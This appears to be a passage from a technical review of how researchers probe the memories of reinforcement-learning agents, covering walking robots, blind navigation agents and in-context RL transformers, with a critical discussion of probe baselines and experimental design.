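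Finding the payload in ẑ with a probe would mostly confirm that step 3 had worked, because the student was trained to copy a code computed from the payload. But training doesn't guarantee that every parameter can be decoded. Reward shaped the teacher's code, and eight numbers may not capture everything about 17 parameters, so the encoder could drop one that made no difference to walking. Probing z would show which parameters the encoder kept, and comparing that with a probe on ẑ would show which of those can be inferred from half a second of history.

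In implicit system identification, by contrast, training never requires the policy's memory to reproduce a parameter. Finding the pelvis's centre of mass in Cassie's LSTM is therefore evidence about what reward alone can produce, unlike finding friction in ẑ.

Kumar and colleagues covered the real robot's feet in plastic, had it walk across an oily sheet, and plotted two of the eight numbers in ẑ for one trial. Both shifted when the robot began to slip and stayed shifted after its gait had recovered. Evidently ẑ responds to a slippery floor, but one plot cannot show whether it encodes friction or only that the feet are sliding.

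Later versions keep the same split between teacher and student. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) applies the method to Cassie and adds a stage that retrains the policy to cope with the student's imperfect estimates. *Feeling Through the Load* (2026) trains four-legged robots to carry payloads. Its student is a recurrent network, but it is still trained to match a fixed code from a teacher.

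### Estimators that output the parameter itself

Other systems train a module to estimate the hidden parameter explicitly. In *PrivilegedDreamer*, Byrd, Crandell and colleagues (2025) started from DreamerV2, an agent that learns a predictive model of its environment and trains its policy on episodes the model generates. They added a separate LSTM, trained on the true values, to estimate a parameter such as the friction under a simulated walker or the mass of an object held by a robot arm. The predictive model, the policy and the value function all receive this estimate, which came within 5% of the true value after a few steps.

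In the arm task, the robot must put heavy objects on the left and light ones on the right, so the correct action depends on mass. The full system scored 555, compared with 168 for plain DreamerV2. Byrd and colleagues also tried a simpler version that only added a training objective for predicting the parameter from DreamerV2's existing memory, and it scored 88. Versions without the separate estimator took more than 500 steps to find the parameter in one task, or settled on a wrong value. Training a memory to predict a parameter evidently does not guarantee accurate predictions.

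An estimator also needs a target that the robot's history can determine. *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) trains its module to output the net force on the robot along three axes rather than the payload causing it. Different payloads can produce the same force, so the force is easier to infer.

### A humanoid's code with no decodable parameters

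Chamachot tested whether such supervision produces a memory that people can read. The policy controlled a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. A transformer compressed the last eight observations and actions, covering 160 milliseconds, into a code of 24 numbers. Chamachot divided the code into slices for friction, mass, motor strength, contact stiffness and action delay. During training, a small network called an auxiliary head predicted each parameter from its slice. The policy received the whole code and the current observation.

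The comparison policy was an LSTM with 128 units, trained without such supervision. The table gives the R² of the better of two probes, one linear and one with a hidden layer.

| Parameter | Supervised code | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Mass | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Motor strength | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Contact stiffness | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Action delay | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Chamachot also clamped each slice, holding it at a fixed value while the humanoid walked. If the policy relied on the friction slice, for example, clamping it should have lowered the reward. The average change was 0.007 for friction and at most 0.021 for any slice, against a total reward of about −4.5, and no single test changed the reward by as much as 0.05. Since the probes had found no friction in the friction slice, clamping it could hardly have removed information about friction. The test does show that no slice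 mattered much by itself. The slices may have carried overlapping information, because the code mainly used only about five of its 24 dimensions, and clamping one slice leaves the others intact.

The supervision did not improve walking either. Across ten training runs of each kind, it raised the reward by 0.03, a difference small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.73).

This null result may not hold with longer training or a longer history. Training lasted 10 million steps, about 14 minutes on a laptop's graphics processor, compared with 50 million steps for Cassie's policies and 1.2 billion for the teacher in rapid motor adaptation. The history covered only 160 milliseconds, less than a fifth of a stride if the humanoid's stride is similar to the 0.84-second cycle of Cassie's clock. Many windows this short would contain no slip and no new footfall, which are the events most likely to reveal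 friction.

The auxiliary heads never learned their targets. Their total squared error fell from 7.2 to 3.7, but a head can reduce its error a good deal just by learning the average value of its parameter. That probably explains most of the drop, since the probes then found nothing. Because this attempt at supervision failed, we cannot learn from it how successful supervision would have affected the code or the policy.

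Contradicting the probes, Chamachot's nearest-neighbour estimate of mutual information favoured the supervised code over the LSTM on friction and the other four parameters. The overall estimate was 0.34 bits for the code and 0.04 for the LSTM. The software routine scores each number in the memory separately, so it may largely miss information that the LSTM spreads over many units. The code might also contain information in a form too complicated for the probes, so their failure to read the parameters from it does not show that it was empty.

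The low LSTM scores need a separate explanation, since an LSTM can accumulate evidence for longer than 160 milliseconds. Inferring friction may have done little to improve reward. When Chamachot set friction to extreme values and changed nothing else, the LSTM's reward worsened by only 1.5%, and the supervised policy's improved slightly. The study has no untrained-network baseline, so even the LSTM's score of 0.10 may not result from training.

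In other settings, information supervised during training can be decoded from a policy's activations. In *SleepWalking*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent walking policy that cannot see the terrain, with an added objective to reconstruct the robot's true state and the ground beneath it. The reconstructions are not used to compute the action, but linear probes could still recover some of these quantities from the layer just before it. The targets were quantities at the next control step. Many of them change as the robot moves and immediately affect where it should put its feet, so they are easier to infer and more useful than a constant such as contact stiffness.

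### A ball, a maze and one value of friction

In *DynamicsExplorer* (2020), He, Lee and colleagues at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL) examined an LSTM policy that uses a robot arm to tilt a circular maze and roll a ball through a series of gates to the centre. They trained it in simulation with a single friction value, then tested it from 12 starting positions at ten friction values between zero and twice the training value. With high friction the ball tended to get stuck, and with low friction it tended to overshoot a gate, mostly when it started from the top right.

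Their software displays the LSTM's hidden state over time and searches for episodes with similar patterns. A search for the pattern just before one overshoot returned six close matches, and the ball overshot the same gate in all six. He and colleagues also found two directions in the hidden state that followed the ball's position and the maze's tilt near one gate and contributed to the choice of action. The relationship did not hold in the rest of the maze, and they did not examine the cell state, where an LSTM is more likely to store a constant.

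None of this shows that the memory represents friction, and there is little reason to expect it to, because friction never varied in training. A probe might still find friction, because the ball rolls faster on a slippery surface, so any memory that tracks the ball's motion also carries a trace of friction. These LSTM states would make a useful baseline for a policy trained on many friction values, in the same way as Cassie's unrandomized LSTM. A further 300 training steps with the ball starting at the top right eliminated the overshooting, but this fix did not involve inferring friction either.

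### Memory that runs in circles

Siekmann and colleagues plotted the memory of a Cassie policy along its two main directions of variation. The states formed a ring of 28 clusters, one for each tick of the walking clock. Such cyclic activity does not require memory, since the memoryless policy's activations also formed a loop. Both policies received the clock as an input. In *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion*, Jia, Roche and How (2026) found that the internal activity of a memoryless walking policy oscillated at about the robot's step frequency and at twice that frequency.

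*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports cycles in recurrent policies that do not walk. The agents solved the same maze or video-game level repeatedly, keeping their memory between attempts. Once an agent had found a good route, its memory settled into a closed loop that repeated on every attempt. When the researchers disturbed the memory or the agent's position, the loop soon re-formed. Under the same test, small disturbances grew in networks with random weights.

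The position of the loop depended on the route, and similar routes had loops close together. Li and colleagues tested whether this mattered by giving agents memory states from a settled loop. When they kept only the directions most closely related to the route and randomized the rest, agents typically settled in about 50 steps instead of 250. Randomizing only the route-related directions removed the benefit. They have not tested continuous control, so it remains open whether a walking robot's memory has a separate loop for each value of friction.

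If it does, the shape of the loops affects what a probe can find. Suppose the memory consists of two numbers that trace a circle as the phase of the stride φ advances, and that friction θ, scaled to have an average of zero, changes the circle's radius:

m = ((1 + 0.1θ)·cos φ, (1 + 0.1θ)·sin φ)

A linear probe fitted to states from all phases has an R² of zero, because a larger circle raises each number in one half of the stride and lowers it in the other. A small neural network can recover θ exactly by computing the radius. A linear probe can also recover θ exactly if it is fitted only to states from one phase, such as the moment when the left foot lands. This might be one reason why Chamachot's nonlinear probe predicted friction from the LSTM's state better than the linear one did.

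If friction moved the centre of the circle instead, averaging the memory over a full stride would remove the phase and preserve the shift in the centre, but it would erase a difference in radius. A study that reports only a linear probe on states from mixed phases can therefore miss a parameter that the memory encodes perfectly.

### Inferring a parameter or tolerating it

Whether a policy infers a parameter depends as much on the range of values it trained on as on the parameter itself. Siekmann and colleagues varied the pelvis's centre of mass over 31 cm because they suspected that the simulated centre of mass was wrong. If they had varied it over only 2 cm, a single gait might have worked for every value, and the policy's memory might have held no more information about it than the memory of the LSTM trained without randomization.

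Kumar and colleagues compared the robust policy with a teacher that was given all 17 parameters at once. Repeating the comparison with one parameter revealed at a time would show which ones are useful for a walking policy to infer. If the gap between the teacher and the robust policy is close to zero for a parameter, robustness is the better explanation for success, even if a probe can decode that parameter. A policy without the teacher's information can close a large gap only by inferring something about the parameter, which requires the robot's movements to reveal it.

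Siekmann and colleagues proposed studying how large a disturbance must be before a recurrent policy accounts for it instead of tolerating it. The experiment would train policies on progressively wider parameter ranges and probe them all on the same histories. If policies begin to infer parameters when robustness is no longer enough, their memories should become more informative than an unrandomized policy's at about the width where the robust policy starts to perform worse than the teacher. For Cassie's pelvis, only one width has been tested, and the result indicates inference. For the joints, the decoder results fit robustness, but nobody has measured how much better Cassie would walk if its policy were given their damping and mass.

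## Maps of unseen buildings in the memory of navigation agents

A building's layout is also an environment parameter, since it is hidden from the policy and stays the same throughout the episode. It is a harder target for a probe than friction or mass. A floor plan on a 96-by-96 grid has 9,216 cells, each either open floor or not, so the probe must predict thousands of related values instead of one. The agent also learns the plan piece by piece. Every step on a floor adds evidence about the same friction value, but exploring the kitchen reveals almost nothing about the position of the bedroom door. Even an ideal observer would know some areas nearly perfectly and have to guess the rest from what houses are usually like.

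The agent's path also reveals part of the layout. The agent can only have stood on open floor, so a probe could decode a partial floor plan from a memory that held only past positions. A policy can also use its path in place of memory. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) describes a transformer agent with a context of only three tokens that has to remember whether it saw a circle or a key. The agent learned to follow a different path for each cue, so its recent observations continued to indicate which one it had seen.

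### A blind agent in an unfamiliar house

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained an agent with no vision in digital replicas of 483 real buildings and tested it in 18 others. The agent had to reach a point specified relative to its start, such as 5 m north and 2 m west. At each step it could move forward 25 cm, turn 10° left or right, or stop.

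The agent receives the goal's coordinates, its own position and heading relative to the start, its previous action and a signal that it is close to the goal. It has no camera or collision sensor. Its memory is an LSTM with three layers of 512 units, so the hidden and cell states together contain 3,072 numbers. The reward depends on progress along the shortest walkable route and on stopping at the goal. The building's layout therefore affects the reward, but no training objective requires the agent to represent that layout.

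Path efficiency in the table is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, averaged over episodes, with failures counted as zero.

| Agent | Success | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Bug algorithm with an oracle | 100% | 46% |
| Agent with a depth camera, from earlier work | 94.0% | 83.0% |

A bug algorithm heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits until it gets past. In this comparison, an oracle also told it the better direction to turn at each wall. The blind agent's routes were still considerably shorter, but this alone doesn't show that it remembers the building. It might have learned from 483 buildings how rooms and corridors are usually arranged, and that knowledge would be in its weights rather than its memory.

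To test how much history the agent needs, Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt its memory at every step from only the last k observations. With k = 1 it almost never reached the goal, and performance kept improving until k was about 1,000, which corresponds to 89 m of travel. The figure of 1,000 is rough because the agent was not trained with memories that start partway through a journey and include actions it might not have chosen had it started there. Agents trained with a fixed k did better than the original agent limited to the same k. But even with k = 256, the largest value the team could train, they performed worse than the agent with unlimited memory.

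Since the agent cannot see walls, it finds them by bumping into them. If it tries to move forward and its position changes less than usual, it has probably hit something. A linear probe on the memory state predicted whether the last action had caused a collision with 98% accuracy, and a probe using only ten of the 3,072 units reached 96%. The paper compares this with 50% for guessing, which would be the right baseline only if half of all actions caused collisions. Detecting a collision also requires only the last action and the resulting change in position. The result therefore shows that the agent's memory registers contact with walls, which could be used to build a map, but it does not show that the agent remembers where those walls are.

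### Decoding the floor plan

Wijmans and colleagues trained a large neural network, the decoder, to predict the floor plan as a 96-by-96 grid from the agent's final memory state. They tested it on 5,000 episodes in buildings new to both the agent and the decoder, and scored only places within 2.5 m of somewhere the agent had been. The score was intersection over union, which is the number of cells that both the prediction and the true plan mark as open floor, divided by the number that at least one of them marks.

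Plans decoded from the trained agent's memory scored 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for an untrained network taken along the same paths. If the predicted and true areas are the same size, about half of the predicted floor is correct at 32.5%, and a little over a fifth at 12.5%. The decoded plans are rough, but training clearly made the memory more informative.

It is less clear what the memory contains, because an untrained LSTM is a weak baseline for episodes that last hundreds of steps. With small random weights, its forget gates are near 0.5, so an entry in the cell state shrinks to about a millionth of its size after 20 steps. Any network that learned to retain its past positions would do better, even if its memory held no information about where the walls are. A decoder fitted to the list of positions the agent had visited would be a much stronger baseline, but the study doesn't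 include one. Such a decoder might do quite well. For example, if the agent walks down a corridor 2 m wide with no other open space nearby, marking a strip 1 m wide along its path gives a score of 50%.

The decoder could often predict the layout of places the agent had never visited. For example, when the agent had walked close to one wall, the decoder tended to draw a second wall parallel to it, forming a corridor. But the decoder was trained on many floor plans, so it could have learned that walls come in parallel pairs and added the second wall without finding it in the agent's memory. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that these predictions also depend on knowledge of how buildings are structured, and they describe the agent's memory as necessary but not sufficient for them.

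An appendix to the paper repeats the analysis on an agent with a depth camera, with conflicting results. Intersection over union was slightly lower for the trained agent's memory than for the untrained network's (40.1% against 42.9%), but balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on open and blocked cells, was higher (61.8% against 53.1%). The two measures can disagree because a decoder can get a respectable overlap without any information about the layout. If 43% of the cells are open, marking every cell as open gives an intersection over union of 43% and a balanced accuracy of 50%, close to the untrained network's scores.

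Wijmans and colleagues conclude that there is no convincing evidence either way on whether sighted agents build maps. They suggest that a camera allows easier solutions, so training is less likely to produce a map. A sighted agent might also remember only which places connect to which and use its camera to fill in the details when it arrives. In either case, the blind agent's result may not hold for the sighted agents that most engineers build.

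### Giving one agent's memory to another

The study's most distinctive experiment is a memory transplant:

1. The blind agent walks from a start S to a goal T in a building it has never been in.
2. A second blind agent with the same architecture is placed at S. Its memory is set to the first agent's final memory state.
3. The second agent walks to T. In another version, it begins at T and walks back to S.
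4. Reinforcement learning trains the second agent on many such trips in the training buildings, while the first agent stays frozen.
5. The team tests the pair in new buildings, so anything specific that the second agent knows about a building at the outset must come from the transplanted memory.

The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. A fairer comparison is with second agents that started with an empty memory or with the memory of an untrained network that had been taken along the same path. These controls scored about 72%, so the benefit of the transplanted memory is 13 points rather than 22, which is still large. The controls outscored the first agent partly because the team left out trips on which the first agent had failed. Counting only its successes would raise the first agent's score to about 66%. The trip back to S went equally well.

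This goes further than decoding a floor plan because the second agent is trained only on reward for reaching the goal, never on floor plans. The memory must therefore contain information that helps in choosing where to walk, whereas a map decoder could succeed with information that doesn't help with that. However, the second agent is still a kind of probe. It needed its own full training to read these memories, and its success doesn't show that the first agent reads them in the same way.

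The transplant also does not show whether the memory holds a layout or a route. If the memory contained only the path from S to T with the loops removed, the second agent could follow that path in either direction, cutting corners wherever it seemed safe, and would still do much better than an agent with an empty memory.

Wijmans and colleagues argue that the memory holds more than this, because the second agent crosses ground the first one never covered. They give the example of crossing a room diagonally instead of following two of its sides. On trips where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent was on average 0.32 m from the nearest point of the first agent's path when walking to T, and 0.55 m when walking back. But a forward step is 0.25 m, so the average departure is only one or two steps, and an agent cutting the corners of a remembered route could produce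 a departure that small. The average may hide a few long shortcuts, which would be much better evidence.

A more decisive test would send the second agent somewhere new, such as a room that the first agent passed but never had as a goal, or would close a door on the remembered route. A stored layout would help the agent find another way round much more than a stored route would.

In another variant, the team trained a second agent with no senses, not even a reading of its position or heading, so it had to track both from the transplanted memory and its own actions. It often completed trips of up to 5 m, which is impressive, but a remembered route would be enough for this too.

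### Forgotten detours

The first agent often explores dead ends. Wijmans and colleagues marked the detours in 216 episodes by hand, counting any stretch of path that roughly formed a loop. They found at least one detour in 62% of episodes, and the average detour took 101 steps and covered 8.2 m. The second agent mostly skipped these detours.

To test whether the first agent's memory still contained the detours, the team trained decoders to predict where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. For positions 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 m, compared with 3.2 m for a decoder given a memory state from a different journey. Errors were larger for positions on a detour. The team concludes that the agent forgets detours and keeps what is relevant to reaching its goal. Similarly, the networks studied by Lambrechts and colleagues gradually lost information about variables that did not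 affect the reward.

Some of the difference may arise because the team measured error relative to the distance between the agent's past and present positions. An agent that has spent part of the last 100 steps walking in a loop has usually ended up closer to where it was, so the same error is a larger percentage of that distance. An error of 1 m counts as 20% if the two positions are 5 m apart, but as 50% if they are 2 m apart. In the paper's example, a separate decoder that drew every place the agent had visited was also less confident about a detour, which supports the team's explanation without depending on this measure.

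If agents do forget detours, a low score on a whole floor plan is hard to interpret, because the agent may have mapped a side room while it was there and discarded it on leaving. Probing the memory during the detour and again 50 steps later would distinguish forgetting the room from never having stored it. It would also help to score places near the useful route separately from dead ends, since a single average can hide a precise memory of the area around the route.

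Forgetting also complicates the use of shortcuts as evidence that the second agent consults a map to find a better path. Wijmans and colleagues themselves suggest that the agent's path is shorter partly because the memory no longer contains the detours.

### Position, layout and which building it is

A memory can contain the agent's position without the layout of the building, and it can identify a familiar building without containing its floor plan. Wijmans and colleagues trained blind agents in a single building with fixed coordinates. These agents learned nearly perfect routes there but failed every time in a new building. The layout was in their weights, so their memory only had to contain their position during an episode.

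With a set of familiar buildings, the policy must also identify which one it is in. Six bits are enough to identify one of 64 buildings. If researchers fit and test a floor-plan decoder on the same 64, it can memorize the plans and use those six bits to look up the right one. It could then produce thousands of correct cells from a memory that contains no layout. The T-shaped maze that Lambrechts and colleagues used is the smallest case, with one bit distinguishing its two layouts. Testing on buildings that neither the agent nor the decoder has encountered rules out this kind of lookup.

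Position is the easiest of these to test and has been tested the longest. In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016), a decoder located the best of several agents in a maze with 85.5% accuracy, compared with about 50% for a memoryless agent and a plain LSTM. In another maze, whose two ends looked almost identical, a decoder was only 68.5% accurate on one agent and 87.8% accurate on a plain LSTM. The paper suggests that the agent doesn't need to know which end it is at, because the same behaviour works at both. Decoding the current position of the blind agent of Wijmans and colleagues would show little, because position is one of its inputs.

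Being able to decode an agent's position from its memory is weak evidence that the memory also encodes the layout of its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probed a language model moving through grid worlds and recovered the approximate locations of the agent and the goal, but little detail about the walls. *From Text to Space* (2025) used probes to predict the "full configuration" of a five-by-five grid from a language model's activations, but that configuration consists only of the agent's cell and the goal's cell. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) likewise decodes position and the direction of the goal from a transformer that learns in context. The benchmark in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) probes and scores wall layout separately from object locations, so the two are not confused.

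### Agents that see, and agents that repeat a maze

*What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) probed agents that use a camera to find objects or coordinates in simulated rooms. The probes predicted which of 36 points around the agent it could reach and whether it had visited its current location before. All the agents received the same journeys, recorded from people steering through the rooms, and untrained networks served as baselines. The paper reports that the object-finding agents encode both reachable places and past visits. Visit history has to come from memory, but reachability is weaker evidence of a map because the current image already shows many nearby obstacles.

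*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Jin and Jia, 2025) makes the stronger claim that a recurrent agent internalizes direction, distance and the layout of obstacles. The agent sees only the three-by-three block of cells around it and attempts the same ten-by-ten maze repeatedly, keeping its memory between attempts. Jin and Jia converted each path into a small image and looked for combinations of memory units that correlated with combinations of pixels. The ten strongest correlations were all above 0.8.

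Those images show the paths but not the walls. Walls limit which paths are possible, so a memory aligned with the path carries some information about the walls, but the analysis doesn't test whether the agent knows about walls away from its route. Jin and Jia also inserted memory states associated with a good route, and agents then settled on a route in about 50 steps instead of 250, the same figures that Li, Wu and colleagues later reported for their maze agents. Remembering the good route would explain the improvement at least as well as remembering the maze.

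Some engineers doubt that ordinary recurrent memories learn maps well enough to be useful. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that policies with these memories do well in structured indoor environments with discrete actions, but often do worse with continuous movement in the real world. The blind agent was tested in the easier setting, since it moved through digitized buildings in noiseless 25 cm steps.

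*Remember Where You Walk* (2026) explicitly trains a legged robot's memory to hold a map. The memory is arranged as a grid of places, and during training an extra output has to reconstruct the maze from it. A probe that found the maze there would mostly confirm that this training had worked. The same applies to probing for the payload in the student network of rapid motor adaptation.

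## Task identity in the contexts of in-context reinforcement learning transformers

The blind navigation agent had to compress what it learned about a building into 3,072 numbers. A transformer can instead keep every past transition in its context, including those from earlier episodes. In-context reinforcement learning uses this record to improve at an unfamiliar task without changing the model's weights. The hidden parameter here is the task's identity, such as which square of a dark room contains the goal.

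### Imitating a learner or an expert

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained such a model by imitation:

1. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on each of many tasks, and save all its observations, actions and rewards as a learning history.
2. Cut stretches from these histories that are long enough to span several episodes.
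3. Train a transformer to predict each action from everything before it in the stretch.
4. On a new task, start with an empty context and let the transformer act. Add each new transition to the context, and drop the oldest when the context is full.

The source algorithm improves over the course of a history. To predict its next action, the transformer has to work out what the algorithm would have learned from the rewards so far. A transformer trained only on expert histories, which show no improvement, mostly failed to explore or learn. The first signs of learning appeared when the context covered about one episode, and near-optimal learning required two to four episodes.

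The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, imitates an expert instead. It receives a set D of transitions from a task τ, along with a query state s, and learns to predict the optimal action a* in that state. By the same argument that Ortega and colleagues made for recurrent meta-learners, a model that fits its training data perfectly will output

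P(a* | s, D) = Σ_τ P(τ | D) · π*_τ(a* | s)

where π*_τ is the optimal policy for task τ. Drawing an action from this distribution is equivalent to drawing a task from the posterior and taking the best action for it, a strategy known as posterior sampling. On bandit problems with five levers, DPT performed as well as Thompson sampling, the classic algorithm of this kind, although nobody had trained it to explore.

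The equivalence is less exact when a task takes many steps. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Posterior sampling picks one side and keeps to it for the whole episode, whereas DPT samples again at every step and may switch back and forth. The proof by Lee and colleagues therefore concerns a modified model, which also receives its own earlier actions in the episode and treats them as optimal. After one step to the left, this model assigns more probability to goals on the left. A probe might then decode a goal on the left when nothing in the context indicates one, because the model has only picked a hypothesis to act on.

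*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treated DPT as a special case of a more general theory of supervised pretraining. By 2025, neuroscientists were using DPT to train networks whose workings they could study.

### A copy of the evidence or a conclusion from it

When an agent finds the goal in a dark room, its context gains a transition that contains the goal's coordinates and a reward of 1. A probe on that transition's token can read the goal directly from the input, even if the model has computed nothing. It is again better to probe the token from which the model produces its action. This is the latest transition's token in the original DPT, where the query comes first, and the query token in some later models, where the query comes last.

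The order also affects what the other tokens contain, because a token in these models receives information only from earlier ones. If the query comes first, the model can discard whatever is irrelevant to it while processing each transition. If it comes last, the model has to prepare the transitions for any query, so their tokens are more likely to contain general information about the task.

Before the first layer, a query token at the end of the sequence contains only the query state. Each attention layer can then add information from the context, so fitting a probe at each layer shows where information about the task arrives. Probing only the final layer is a poor choice, because by then the model may have reduced its information about the task to a choice of action.

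Even at the query token, a probe may recover little more than an average of the inputs, because an untrained transformer spreads its attention fairly evenly over the context. Suppose an agent has visited squares 3 and 7 once each and found the goal at one of them. The average transition is the same whichever square holds the goal, with half a visit to each square and a reward of one half. To locate the goal, the network must either combine square and reward within each token before averaging, or attend more to the rewarded transition. A network with random weights does a little of both, which is another reason to include an untrained-network baseline.

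How researchers collect the context also affects what a probe can decode. The earlier Bayesian calculation could ignore how the policy chose its actions because the policy had no access to θ. But if an expert collected the context, its actions point towards the goal. Learning histories may also leak the goal, less obviously. Laskin and colleagues used source algorithms that pooled the experience of up to 100 actors but saved each actor's history separately, so an actor could head for a goal that only the others had found. On such a history, a probe could decode the goal before the context contains any reward. Letting the transformer collect its own context avoids this.

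Researchers can plot decodability against context length in the same way as against time steps, with an ideal observer for comparison. The dark room used by Laskin and colleagues has 81 squares. If every square is equally likely to contain the goal, then after an agent has visited m different squares, an ideal observer will have found the goal with probability m/81 and can otherwise guess among the remaining 81 − m. Its expected accuracy is

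m/81 + (1 − m/81) · 1/(81 − m) = (m + 1)/81

This rises in a straight line, although the observer goes from guessing to certainty in a single step in any one episode. A gradual average curve is therefore not evidence of gradual inference. A second plot, with context length counted from the first reward, would show how abruptly the model's activations change.

The period before the first reward is a better test of inference. After 40 squares without a reward, the goal must be in one of the other 41, which gives about one bit of information about its location. If a probe on the query token recovers that bit, the model has gathered it from many transitions, since no single transition contains it.

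### Positions, directions and tagged paths

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) examined three-layer transformers trained by the DPT method, with the query placed last. One kind of task was a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal. The other was a tree-shaped maze with seven levels and up to 127 junctions and dead ends, where the goal was always at a dead end. The context came from a random walk, adjusted to resemble how animals explore.

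The model received each location as a list of ten random numbers. The lists were redrawn for every task, and nearby locations had similar lists. A decoder fitted on some tasks therefore can't use the lists to look up positions in another, which rules out the simplest kind of copying.

On grids with new lists and held-out goals, the transformer achieved near-maximal return after encountering the reward only once in its context. If the context contained only a roundabout route to the goal, the transformer took a shortcut in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for a chance policy. The shortcuts often crossed squares the transformer had never seen. It could have relied partly on knowledge in its weights, since every training task used the same five-by-five grid.

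Fang and Rajan fitted ridge decoders on 540 tasks and tested them on another 60. For the grid, they could decode these quantities from the query token by the second layer:

- **The position of the query state**, with a total error of less than one square across the two axes. Corners were easier than the interior.
- **The direction from there to the goal**, with high accuracy. Separate decoders predicted the sine and cosine of the angle, because ordinary regression would treat 1° and 359° as far apart.

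Both could also be decoded from the tokens for individual transitions in the context, which the paper calls memory tokens. A transition on the far side of the grid contains no information about the goal when it enters the model. By the second layer, its token indicated the direction from that square to the goal, so the model must have added that information.

As the context grew, the arrangement of the query activations for different squares became more like the grid. Removing every reward from the context barely changed this arrangement, which suggests that the model works out the layout separately from the goal.

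The 60 test grids were new to the decoders but not to the transformer. Fang and Rajan took them from the transformer's training set because the held-out sets had only two goal squares each. The decoding results for grids are therefore weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks than the behavioural results. For tree mazes, the decoders used tasks that the transformer had never encountered.

In a full tree maze, the agent has to choose between left and right only at the six junctions on the way from the root to the goal. From anywhere else except the goal itself, the best move is back towards the root. Logistic decoders on the memory tokens could predict whether a transition was on this path and which action would reverse it. In the early layers, path membership was easiest to decode for the tokens closest to the goal and those farthest from it. Accuracy at intermediate distances improved in later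 layers.

The decoders were less successful at predicting a location's value, a quantity that shrinks with each step from the goal. On grids, they predicted straight-line distance better than the number of moves, so they were probably decoding the map rather than value. In tree mazes, their predictions were reliable only within two or three steps of the goal, too short a range to guide the agent through the rest of the maze.

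To test which tokens the model relied on, Fang and Rajan stopped the query token from attending to any transition that involved a given location. On grids, this impaired decisions only when done in the second layer, and only for locations near the query or the goal. Blocking the locations in between had little effect. In tree mazes, they also restricted the query token's attention in the last layer to selected transitions. Transitions involving the query location were enough for a correct decision. Of these, those on the path to the goal were sufficient by themselves, regardless of the agent's direction of travel, but those off the path were not.

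From these results they propose a different mechanism for each kind of task. On grids, the model joins neighbouring transitions into a map, computes the direction from the query to the goal, and moves that way. In tree mazes, it works backwards from the goal to the root and tags the transitions along the path while it processes the context. At decision time, it takes the action stored in a tagged transition that contains the query location, or heads for the root if it finds none. This would explain why the reversing action is decodable. If the exploring agent walked up from the goal, the tagged transition records a move towards the root, but the correct action is now the left or right turn that reverses it.

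The blocking experiments are good evidence about where the information comes from. They don't establish that the model uses the decoded direction, because blocking a token near the goal removes all the information in that token. To test this, researchers would have to change the decoded direction in the query activation and check whether the agent turns accordingly.

### Recognizing a known task or estimating a new one

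Even when a probe identifies the task correctly, the model may have inferred the task in one of two very different ways. Suppose a transformer must slide a puck to a mark, and the correct push equals the floor's drag, θ. It is trained on only four floors, with drags of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Each transition in the context provides a measurement of θ with normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.2.

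A recognizer has the four values in its weights and uses the context to infer which one applies. Its push is their average, weighted by the posterior. An estimator has no list of floors and averages the measurements. After 40 measurements, that average is typically off by 0.03, while neighbouring floors differ by 0.2. A probe could therefore identify the training floor from either model's activations in more than 99% of episodes.

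The two models behave differently on other floors. The table gives their pushes when the measurements happen to average exactly the true drag.

| Actual drag | Estimator | Recognizer, 4 measurements | Recognizer, 40 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (training floor) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.45 (in between) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 (outside the range) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With a short context, the recognizer can look like an estimator. After four measurements it still splits its weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and the weighted average happens to be close to the true value. More measurements make its estimate worse, because it shifts nearly all the weight to the nearest floor from training. In-between tasks therefore distinguish the two best when the context is long.

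The exact midpoint is a bad test because, on a floor with a drag of 0.5, the recognizer's pushes average 0.5 across episodes even though it has settled on 0.4 or 0.6 in most of them. A probe that can only output one of the four training floors will label a drag of 0.45 as 0.4 for both models, so researchers need to use a probe that outputs a continuous value or compare the pushes directly.

### Both strategies in models of Markov chains

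In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied this distinction in a setting without actions or rewards. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, each with ten states and its own table of 100 transition probabilities. The model receives a sequence from one chain and predicts the next state. It can do this by identifying the chain and using its memorized table, or by counting how often each state has followed the current one in the sequence.

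Gibson and colleagues compared the models' predictions with ideal versions of both strategies and found that the number of chains largely determined which one a model learned. With fewer than about 94 chains, a model learned to recognize them and predicted poorly on new ones, while with more it learned to estimate and could handle new chains. Given enough further training, a model that had learned to estimate gradually switched to recognition, unless the number of chains exceeded a limit they estimate at about 7,000. Two copies of the same model could therefore use different strategies just because one had trained for longer.

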